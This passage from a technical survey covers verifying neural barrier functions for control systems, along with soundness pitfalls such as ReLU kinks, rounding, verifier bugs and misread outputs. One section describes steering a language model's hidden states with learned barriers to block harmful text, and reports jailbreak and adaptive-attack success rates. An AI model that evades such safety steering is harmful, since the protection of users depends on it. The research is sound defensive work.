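Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the bounds are distributed. In the sign convention used here, their account is that regular training leaves LightCROWN's lower bounds on the Lie derivative clustered just above zero, while the baseline's are more spread out and some are well above zero. A bound just above zero passes when the slope is 0, but only the higher bounds pass when the slope is positive. This may describe the data correctly, but a higher lower bound is tighter, so if both methods are sound, the baseline was tighter on those boxes.

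A more likely explanation is that exact derivative ranges discard the dependence on the state, while linear bounds keep it. This is an inference from how the methods work, and the paper doesn't test it. The running example, which also has a single hidden layer of tanh neurons, shows the effect. On the interval from 1.4 to 1.6, the linear bounds on J are tighter at both ends than LightCROWN's.

For one hidden layer, well-chosen lines can never be worse than exact ranges, because a derivative's exact range corresponds to two horizontal lines, at its maximum and minimum, which are among the valid choices. But a program that picks its lines by a fixed rule may pick badly, especially on a wide region. On the interval from 0 to 3, the upper line for the second neuron's derivative may be the tangent at any input between 0 and 0.27. If the lower line for the first neuron's derivative touches at its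 midpoint, the tangent at 0.27 gives a lower bound on J of −1.46, far below LightCROWN's −1.00. The tangent at 0.03 gives −0.96, and the true minimum is −0.93.

This would explain why LightCROWN gained most on the quadrotor. With only six cells per axis, the boxes are wide, which is where badly chosen lines loosen the bounds the most. On smaller boxes the lines fit well, and the dependence they preserve matters more.

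Zhang and colleagues say that both methods use the same interval recursion once they have bounds on the activation derivatives. If the baseline's code did that, the reversal would be impossible, so the code must differ from the description. It may keep linear bounds for longer, as the inference requires, or it may contain an error that makes its bounds too tight to be valid, which would produce the same pattern. Recording both Jacobian bounds on the same boxes and comparing them with sampled gradients would show which explanation is right.

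### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training is meant to produce a larger margin, so that even loose bounds may be enough. Hu and colleagues looked for the worse states by searching a cube around each sample, with each side one twentieth of the corresponding variable's range.

In their experiments, the interval method benefited most. For the car with α(s) = s, the rate rose from 44.8 to 69.5 per cent for Wang and colleagues' verifier and from 70.6 to 73.2 per cent for the new method. In LightCROWN's tests, by contrast, adversarial training raised LightCROWN's rate on the quadrotor with slope 0 from 71.2 to 92.8 per cent, but the baseline's rate fell from 48.8 to 37.5 per cent. The training may have repaired violations and widened margins but made the network harder to bound with poorly chosen lines.

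Network size matters too. The rates below are for Hu and colleagues' method on the car with α(s) = 0.1s.

| Hidden layers | Regular training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 55.8 % | 78.8 % |
| 16, 64, 16 | 70.0 % | 77.8 % |
| 64, 128, 64 | 75.2 % | 48.1 % |

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger networks represent the safe set better with regular training, but that adversarial training makes even small networks good enough, so extra size only makes verification harder. Size alone can't explain the last row, because the large network was the easiest to verify after regular training. Adversarial training must have either loosened the large network's bounds or left more violations in it, and the verified rate doesn't show which.

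LightCROWN's bounds stayed tighter than the other methods' on wide networks. For the car, using a network with 128 hidden neurons and slope 0.5, LightCROWN verified 78 per cent of the boxes, while the other two methods each verified 53 per cent, without a clear difference in time.

### How many state variables are feasible

The number of state variables remains the main limit on complete proofs. Vertovec and colleagues completed proofs with up to four state variables, while tests with six by Hu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues left boxes unverified. Hu and colleagues consider more than ten state variables difficult for their method.

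One way to avoid the grid is to choose coordinates in which the invariant set is a box. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, train an invertible neural network T that maps the state to new coordinates. The candidate set is always the cube in which every new coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and training adjusts T until the system appears to stay in the cube. α,β-CROWN then only has to prove that a single time step takes every state in the cube back into the cube.

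The cube is the set where B(x) = 1 − max|Tᵢ(x)| is non-negative, so the result is a barrier function that satisfies the discrete-time condition with a = 1. Song and colleagues applied the method to 45 systems, each with a fixed neural controller: 20 pendulums, 20 cart-poles and 5 aircraft models with six state variables. α,β-CROWN proved an invariant set for all 45. The comparison method found none, but it normally adjusts the controller during the search, and they had to turn this off.

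The proven sets are very small for the six-dimensional aircraft. Before training, experts specified a preferred volume for each system's set. The median proven volume was 73 per cent of the preferred volume for the pendulum, 39 per cent for the cart-pole and 0.02 per cent for the aircraft. However, the aircraft's sets are not small in every direction. The smallest box around such a set has a volume of about 4.2, and the set fills about 0.3 per cent of it, whereas a six-dimensional ball fills 8 per cent of its box. The sets must therefore be thin and slanted, so a user who wants to start the aircraft from a range of independent positions and speeds can choose only a tiny box inside them.

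### Barrier functions on a language model's hidden states

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train barrier functions for a system with far more state variables. They treat a language model writing a response as a dynamical system whose state is the hidden state, the vector of numbers that one of the model's layers computes for the latest token. A five-layer network learns from labelled responses to give positive values to hidden states from harmless text and negative values to those from harmful text. If the hidden state violates the barrier condition while the model is writing, a formula calculates the smallest change to the hidden state that would satisfy the condition.

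Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of the four models tested, has hidden states with 1,536 entries. Halving the range of every entry once would produce 2¹⁵³⁶ boxes, a 463-digit number, so no splitting strategy can cover the space.

Tran and colleagues prove a theorem about the steering step. They assume that, for one step, the change in the hidden state equals a control input that can be any vector. Under this assumption, the calculated change satisfies the barrier inequality, and the safe set is locally invariant. The invariance condition is hard to prove for a pendulum with a weak motor, but it is almost automatic here because an unrestricted input can satisfy the inequality wherever the gradient of B is non-zero. The assumption is harder to justify, because the next hidden state actually comes from the language model after it has chosen another token.

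The separation condition is also unproven, only partly because of dimension. The pendulum's forbidden states are those with an angle above 30 degrees, and a verifier can cover them with boxes. Nobody has such a description of the hidden states that lead to harmful text, only labelled examples, so a verifier has no set on which to prove that B is negative. Tran and colleagues accordingly say that their guarantees depend on whether the learned barriers capture the intended property.

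In experiments on Ministral-8B, steering reduced the average success rate of nine known attack methods from 51.2 to 0.8 per cent. The success rate of an attack that adapts to the defence fell from 74 to 19.6 per cent on the same model, but only from 70 to 53 per cent on Gemma-2-9B.

In this setting, CROWN could prove a weaker property by computing a radius around a given hidden state within which B keeps its sign. This should be feasible because CROWN was designed for image classifiers with thousands of inputs, and a single ball needs no splitting. The result would show that disturbances smaller than the radius can't change the sign of B, but not that B classifies the state correctly.

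## What can invalidate a certificate

The system may leave the safe set even after a verifier has passed every region. The theorem behind the check may not apply to the network, rounding or a programming error may have made a bound too tight, or the real machine may not follow the stated equations. People also misread the tools' output and sometimes discard a valid barrier function.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

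The invariance condition contains the Jacobian of B, and a ReLU network may have no Jacobian at a state where some neuron's input is exactly zero. Software usually fills the gap with a step function. It sets the derivative of ReLU to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and by convention to 0 at zero itself. Random samples almost never hit such states, so it is tempting to ignore them. But the boundary of the safe set can lie exactly on them. Take

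B(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1.

This network equals x for every x ≥ −1 and is negative below that, so its safe set is x ≥ 0. If x' = −1, a state at x = 0 leaves the safe set immediately. At x = 0, the step function gives the first two neurons a derivative of 0 and the third a derivative of 1, so the calculated slope of B is −1 and the calculated Lie derivative is +1. The true slope is 1 and the true Lie derivative is −1, so Nagumo's check should fail, but it passes with a wide margin.

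In the appendix of their paper, Ren and colleagues object to using a step function as the activation's derivative. The gradient version of Nagumo's theorem requires B to be continuously differentiable. Choosing a value for the derivative at the kink doesn't meet this requirement, because the step function still jumps there. They raise this objection against several published methods, including that of Hu and colleagues.

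Hu and colleagues, however, allow a switching neuron the full range of slopes from 0 to 1 rather than a single value. In the example, the slope of B then lies between −1 and 3 and the Lie derivative between −3 and 1, so the check correctly fails.

The full range is enough in general if the resulting bounds enclose the Clarke Jacobian, which replaces the ordinary Jacobian at a kink. The Clarke Jacobian contains every limit of the Jacobians at nearby states, where they exist, as those states approach the kink, and every weighted average of these limits. For |x| at zero, the limits are −1 and 1, so the Clarke Jacobian is the interval from −1 to 1. For the example network at zero, it contains only 1, not the −1 that the step function gives. By Clarke's chain rule, bounds that allow every switching neuron the full range from 0 to 1 always enclose the Clarke Jacobian.

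Suppose the system has no input, or a fixed controller that makes the dynamics Lipschitz continuous, and that the invariance inequality holds for every slope in the enclosure, with α(s) = as. Invariance then follows without an ordinary derivative at the kinks:

1. A ReLU network is Lipschitz continuous, so B has a rate of change at almost every time along a trajectory, and adding up these rates gives the total change in B.
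2. At each such time, the rate equals Jx' for some J in the Clarke Jacobian.
3. The rate is therefore at least −aB, which gives B(t) ≥ B(0)e^(−at), as for a smooth function. A trajectory that starts with B > 0 never reaches zero.
4. A trajectory that starts with B = 0 stays in the safe set if its starting state is a limit of states with B > 0, because its path is then a limit of paths that stay inside. Ren and colleagues make this assumption about the safe set too.

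The objection is correct about the theorem the papers cite and about using a single value at the kink, but it does not show that a verifier using the full range from 0 to 1 is unsound.

When the system has a control input, checking each piece of B separately can miss a failure. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example B(x₁, x₂) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, whose safe set is a diamond. The dynamics are x₁' = x₁ + u and x₂' = −x₁ + 5x₂, with no limit on u. On each of the four flat pieces of B, some input keeps B from falling. At the top corner, (0, 1), the right piece requires u ≤ −5 and the left piece requires u ≥ 5. No input satisfies both, and x₂' = 5 whatever the input is, so the system leaves the safe set.

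A verifier that chooses the input separately for each piece would accept this function, but one that fixes a single input for a box around the kink and then checks it against every slope rejects it. When the controller runs, its input near the kink must also work for every slope. If it uses only the slope of the piece the state is on, its input jumps each time the state crosses the kink.

### Exact checks piece by piece

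The full range from 0 to 1 may include slopes that no piece of the network has. If x' = +1 in the one-dimensional example, the safe set is invariant, but the bounds still include a Lie derivative of −1 at x = 0. Splitting doesn't help unless a cut falls exactly on the kink.

Exact methods avoid this by examining the linear pieces themselves. The Jacobian is constant for each pattern of active and inactive neurons, and only the pieces that meet the boundary of the safe set need to be checked. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues use a generalised form of Nagumo's theorem that needs no gradient. It requires that, at every boundary state, some allowed input moves the state into an adjoining piece, or along its edge, without B decreasing on that piece.

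Their program first uses bounds from auto_LiRPA to find the grid cells that may contain the boundary. Interval bound propagation then lists the possible activation patterns in each cell, and linear programs discard the patterns that don't meet the boundary. Finally, the program solves an optimisation problem for every remaining piece and every place where pieces meet. For a system with two state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, the program took about ten minutes, while dReal had not finished after three hours. For a spacecraft with six state variables and a network with 32 neurons per layer, there were 207,405 pieces on the boundary, and the program took nearly four hours.

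*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of pieces during training by adding a penalty when states in the same part of the boundary activate different neurons. For the spacecraft and a network with four layers of eight neurons, the strongest penalty reduced the count from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the share of the safe region that the barrier function covers. The verifier starts from one boundary piece and finds its neighbours by switching one neuron at a time, so it needs no grid. It also tries quick sufficient tests before solving the full optimisation problem.

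SEEV verified a network for a system with eight state variables in 22 seconds, while the 2023 method had not finished after three hours. The system has twice as many state variables as those in the largest complete proofs by Vertovec and colleagues, but the network had only four layers of 16 neurons. The running time depends mainly on the number of boundary pieces. For the spacecraft, a network with two layers of 16 neurons trained without the penalty had so many pieces that verification timed out.

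Ren and colleagues found a simpler necessary and sufficient condition for systems without a control input. On every piece that contains a full-dimensional patch of the boundary, the piece's slope times f(x) must be non-negative at all boundary states in the piece. Points where pieces meet need no separate check, which saves a lot of work because n pieces that share a point can form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Because the condition is necessary, a single violation refutes the barrier function.

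The new method proved 17 of 24 networks valid and refuted the other 7, in tests on four systems with two to six state variables. The 2023 method verified only 5 of the 24. The new method took between four seconds and almost nine hours, and a network with only 20 hidden neurons took five and a half hours on the six-dimensional system. The search for pieces covers the whole boundary only if the boundary is connected. A safe set with a hole has two separate boundaries, and the search would follow only the one on which it started.

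Exact enumeration still leaves a nonlinear problem to solve on each piece. Ren and colleagues point out that numerical optimisers often return a local minimum, and a non-negative local minimum does not prove that the global minimum is non-negative. For nonlinear systems, they therefore run dReal whenever the optimiser finds no violation. None of these methods is necessary for a tanh network, because it has no kinks.

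### Rounding

The proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers usually store about seven significant digits in 32-bit arithmetic and about sixteen in 64-bit. Rounding can make a verifier's bound slightly too tight, and it can make the network that runs on the machine differ from the one in the proof.

Outward rounding solves the first problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact real value. Another solution is to require a margin larger than the total rounding error. In the running example with 32-bit numbers, rounding changes B by roughly 10⁻⁷, so a margin of 10⁻⁵ is ample. CROWN's upper bound of −0.00008 for forbidden states from 1.54 to 3 meets this margin.

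No fixed margin works for every network, because large weights magnify rounding errors. The spike that a million samples missed consists of two neurons with inputs 10⁷x − 24,999,999 and 10⁷x − 25,000,001. 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are all even integers, so both constants round to 25,000,000, which makes the two neurons identical and removes the spike. A verifier that loads the weights in 32-bit precision could correctly prove that the rounded network is negative on all forbidden states, even though the original network is positive at x = 2.5.

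Interval bound propagation relies on activation functions never decreasing, but rounding can break this assumption. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in real arithmetic, does decrease in places when computed with 32-bit floating-point numbers.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that bounds on a network in exact real arithmetic need not contain the outputs of the deployed network. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if 2²⁴ is subtracted before the 1 is added. Szász and colleagues built image classifiers whose answers changed with the precision or the order of operations. Every verifier they tested, including β-CROWN, missed some of these changes.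 Outward rounding covers the deployed network only if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the deployed program, and some hardware varies the order from run to run.

These classifiers were built to deceive. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests how much rounding matters for ordinary networks. Murray attacked a certifier that proves a classifier's answer stays the same within a given distance of an image. The certifier computes in exact fractions, so only the network's own rounding could cause a false result. For three 32-bit classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and found none at the distances normally used, 0.141 to 0.3. With 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared at distances up to about 0.009.

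Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. At the normal distances, the search now refuted 24 certificates for handwritten digits and 370 for small colour photographs, or 7.9 per cent of the photograph certificates. The certifier could not detect the difference because the altered networks were almost the same as the originals in real arithmetic.

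To fix this, Murray bounds how much the floating-point outputs can differ from the outputs in real arithmetic anywhere in the ball, and adds this bound to the required margin. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted. The theory assumes that the computer evaluates activation functions without rounding, which is true of ReLU but not of tanh, so the theory doesn't yet apply to most smooth barrier functions.

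Rounding at run time is less of a problem for a barrier function than for a classifier. The proof concerns the path of a physical state, so if the controller never evaluates B, rounding in B at run time doesn't matter. Rounding does matter when the controller calculates the control input from B and J, or is itself a neural network. The control input then differs slightly from the one in the proof, and the difference acts like a small disturbance.

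### Faults in the verifiers

A programming error can do far more damage than rounding and is hard to notice. If a verifier reports a property as proved and nobody can find a counterexample, the report may be right or the search may have been too weak. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 verification competition, in which the tool Marabou reported 100 per cent success on a set of vision transformers. The organisers later found the result unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

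To test verifiers against known answers, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. One term in the training loss makes the network give a wrong answer at a chosen input, and another makes it resist attacks everywhere else, so gradient searches don't find the planted input. A verifier that certifies a property with a planted counterexample must have a bug. The tests exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The α,β-CROWN team then proposed a version of the benchmark for the next competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

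The 2026 competition, which α,β-CROWN won again, gave 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for a wrong one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also describes a self-check in ACT, one of the entries. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the results with its bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals an error. The same check can be done for a barrier function by sampling states in a region that passed and comparing B, each entry of J and the left side of the invariance condition with their bounds. It can also catch mistakes in formulas, such as the invalid tanh lines and the wrong sign rule for the control term, if a sample lands where the bound fails.

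Proving the verifier's code correct would give stronger assurance, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature verifier, which is a complex library that runs on several platforms. The verifier can instead write out a proof that a much smaller program can check, so that only the checker has to be correct. Marabou's built-in checker, however, calculates in floating point, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes, so rounding can affect it too.

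*TorchLean* (2026) treats external solvers as untrusted and checks the CROWN-style bounds they export with a small program in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Re-creating the whole α,β-CROWN search inside Lean is still in progress.

In principle, CROWN bounds are well suited to checking by a separate program. The verifier could export the final regions and the lines it used to bound each neuron. The checker would confirm that every line is valid, repeat the backward substitution with exact or outward-rounded arithmetic, and confirm that the regions leave no gaps. It would not have to repeat the gradient descent that chose the lines, or recompute bounds on regions that the verifier later split. But even a perfect checker confirms only the formula it receives, so if the user entered the wrong dynamics, it will confirm a proof about the wrong system.

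### A machine that differs from the model

Real machines have friction, worn motors and loads of uncertain weight. Suppose the true dynamics are x' = f(x) + g(x)u + w, where the disturbance w is unknown but its size never exceeds ε. The disturbance adds Jw to the Lie derivative. By the definition of the dual norm, Jw is at least −ε‖J‖\*, so the invariance condition becomes

max over u in U of J(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) − ε‖J(x)‖\* ≥ 0.

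To account for a disturbance of size up to ε, the verifier can subtract ε times the largest dual norm that its Jacobian bounds allow on a region from its lower bound on the Lie derivative there. In the running example, this norm is 0.834 on [1.4, 1.6], so a disturbance of up to 0.1 lowers the bound from 0.951 to 0.868, and the region still passes.

By this calculation, the region tolerates disturbances of up to 0.951/0.834 = 1.14 without relying on α. This limit is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest Lie derivative with the largest Jacobian magnitude. J is negative here, so the Lie derivative with the disturbance is |J|(x − w), which is non-negative for any w up to 1.4. A verifier can account for the shared factor J by treating w as an additional input with its own range and bounding the whole expression at once.

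It also helps to know which equations contain the modelling error. In the pendulum, θ' = ω is a definition and has none. If the true mass is within 5 per cent of one kilogram, a torque of 3 newton-metres produces an angular acceleration that differs from the model's by up to 0.16. The term to subtract is then 0.16·|∂B/∂ω|, and no ∂B/∂θ term is needed.

*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) studies the same question in discrete time. Its function V is low in safe states and high in forbidden ones, and must fall by at least a fixed amount m at every step until the system reaches a goal. If a disturbance moves the next state by up to δ and V has Lipschitz constant L, V still falls by at least m − Lδ. The guarantee therefore holds for any δ below m/L, and training can raise this limit by reducing L.

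They tried several training methods on a pendulum and a two-dimensional spacecraft docking problem. They then used Marabou to search for the largest disturbance, measured in the maximum norm, for which the conditions still hold.

| Training method | Pendulum | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 0.0094 |
| Limit on the Lipschitz constant | 0.0084 | 0.0172 |
| Larger required decrease | 0.0033 | 0.0156 |
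| Adversarial disturbances | 0.0078 | 0.0131 |

The best certified disturbance limit for the pendulum is 5.6 times that of standard training, but still below 0.01. In simulations with worst-case disturbances of 0.05, well beyond any certified limit, the two methods based on the Lipschitz constant kept the docking success rate above 80 per cent. Adversarial training reached 17 per cent, half the rate of standard training. The certificates cover disturbances to the next state, and the paper leaves errors in the sensors and in the controller's output for future work.

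Another mismatch is that the continuous-time condition assumes the input can change at every instant, while a digital controller holds each input until the next sample. By then the state has moved, so the old input may no longer satisfy the inequality. With the pendulum's rod within 30 degrees of vertical, the angular acceleration is at most 7.9, so in 10 milliseconds ω changes by up to 0.08. If |ω| stays below 1, θ changes by up to 0.01.

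A verifier can account for this by widening each box by these amounts on every side and proving that one input works on the whole widened box. The controller can then hold that input for a full period, because the state cannot leave the widened box before the next sample. Verifying the discrete-time condition proves safety only at the sampling times, so the state could leave the safe set and return between samples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the α term in LightCROWN helps when a sampled system steps across the boundary, because it pulls the state back. But the verifier proves this pull only at states outside the safe set where it also checked the inequality.

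### Results that people misread

LightCROWN returns "unsafe" both when it refutes a certificate and when it runs out of splits. In the second case the result is inconclusive, like "unknown" from α,β-CROWN or "δ-sat" from dReal.

A counterexample can be real for one controller without invalidating the barrier function. For an aircraft that has to avoid a tree trunk, dReal found a state where the barrier condition failed under the controller used in training. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues examined that state and found that the barrier function B fell at a rate of 1.30 with the training controller but rose slightly with no steering. The controller caused the failure, and their own method verified B.

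Tolerances can make a valid proof appear to fail. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the stated constraints only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026, under which a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it satisfies the original constraints exactly. For a barrier function, a state with B(x) = −10⁻⁶ is not a counterexample even if the left side of the barrier condition is negative there, because the state lies outside the safe set.

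An error in the query can also invalidate a certificate. In the competition's format, the file describes a violation, so "unsat" means no violation exists and the property is proved. If a user enters the desired property instead, "unsat" means the property holds nowhere in the box. A box with its lower and upper limits swapped contains no states, so a solver can return "unsat" for it regardless of the network.

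### Checks for an auditor

- Compare the formula in the code with the intended conditions, including the sign convention, the units, the limits on the input and the choice of α. Confirm that B is non-negative at the required starting states, since an empty safe set passes everything else.
- Confirm that every region passed and that the regions cover all the states they should. If the verifier checked only the boundary, it must have found the boundary with guaranteed bounds, because corner signs can miss part of it.
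- Check that the verified network has the same weights, precision and input scaling as the one in use.
- Sample states in the verified regions and compare the true values with the reported bounds. A discrepancy larger than rounding can explain means that the verifier has a bug.
- Run the verifier on functions with known faults, such as the running example with the spike at 2.5 (in 64-bit precision) or the diamond with no valid input at its corner. It must not report success.
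- For a ReLU network, find out which derivatives the verifier allows at a kink and whether one input has to work for all of them.
- Find the smallest margin in the proof and compare it with a proven limit on the rounding error. Recompute the tightest regions with outward rounding.
- Ask how large a disturbance and how long a sampling period the proof allows, and compare both with measurements on the real machine.
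- Recalculate any reported counterexample in high precision, trying every corner of the set of allowed inputs.
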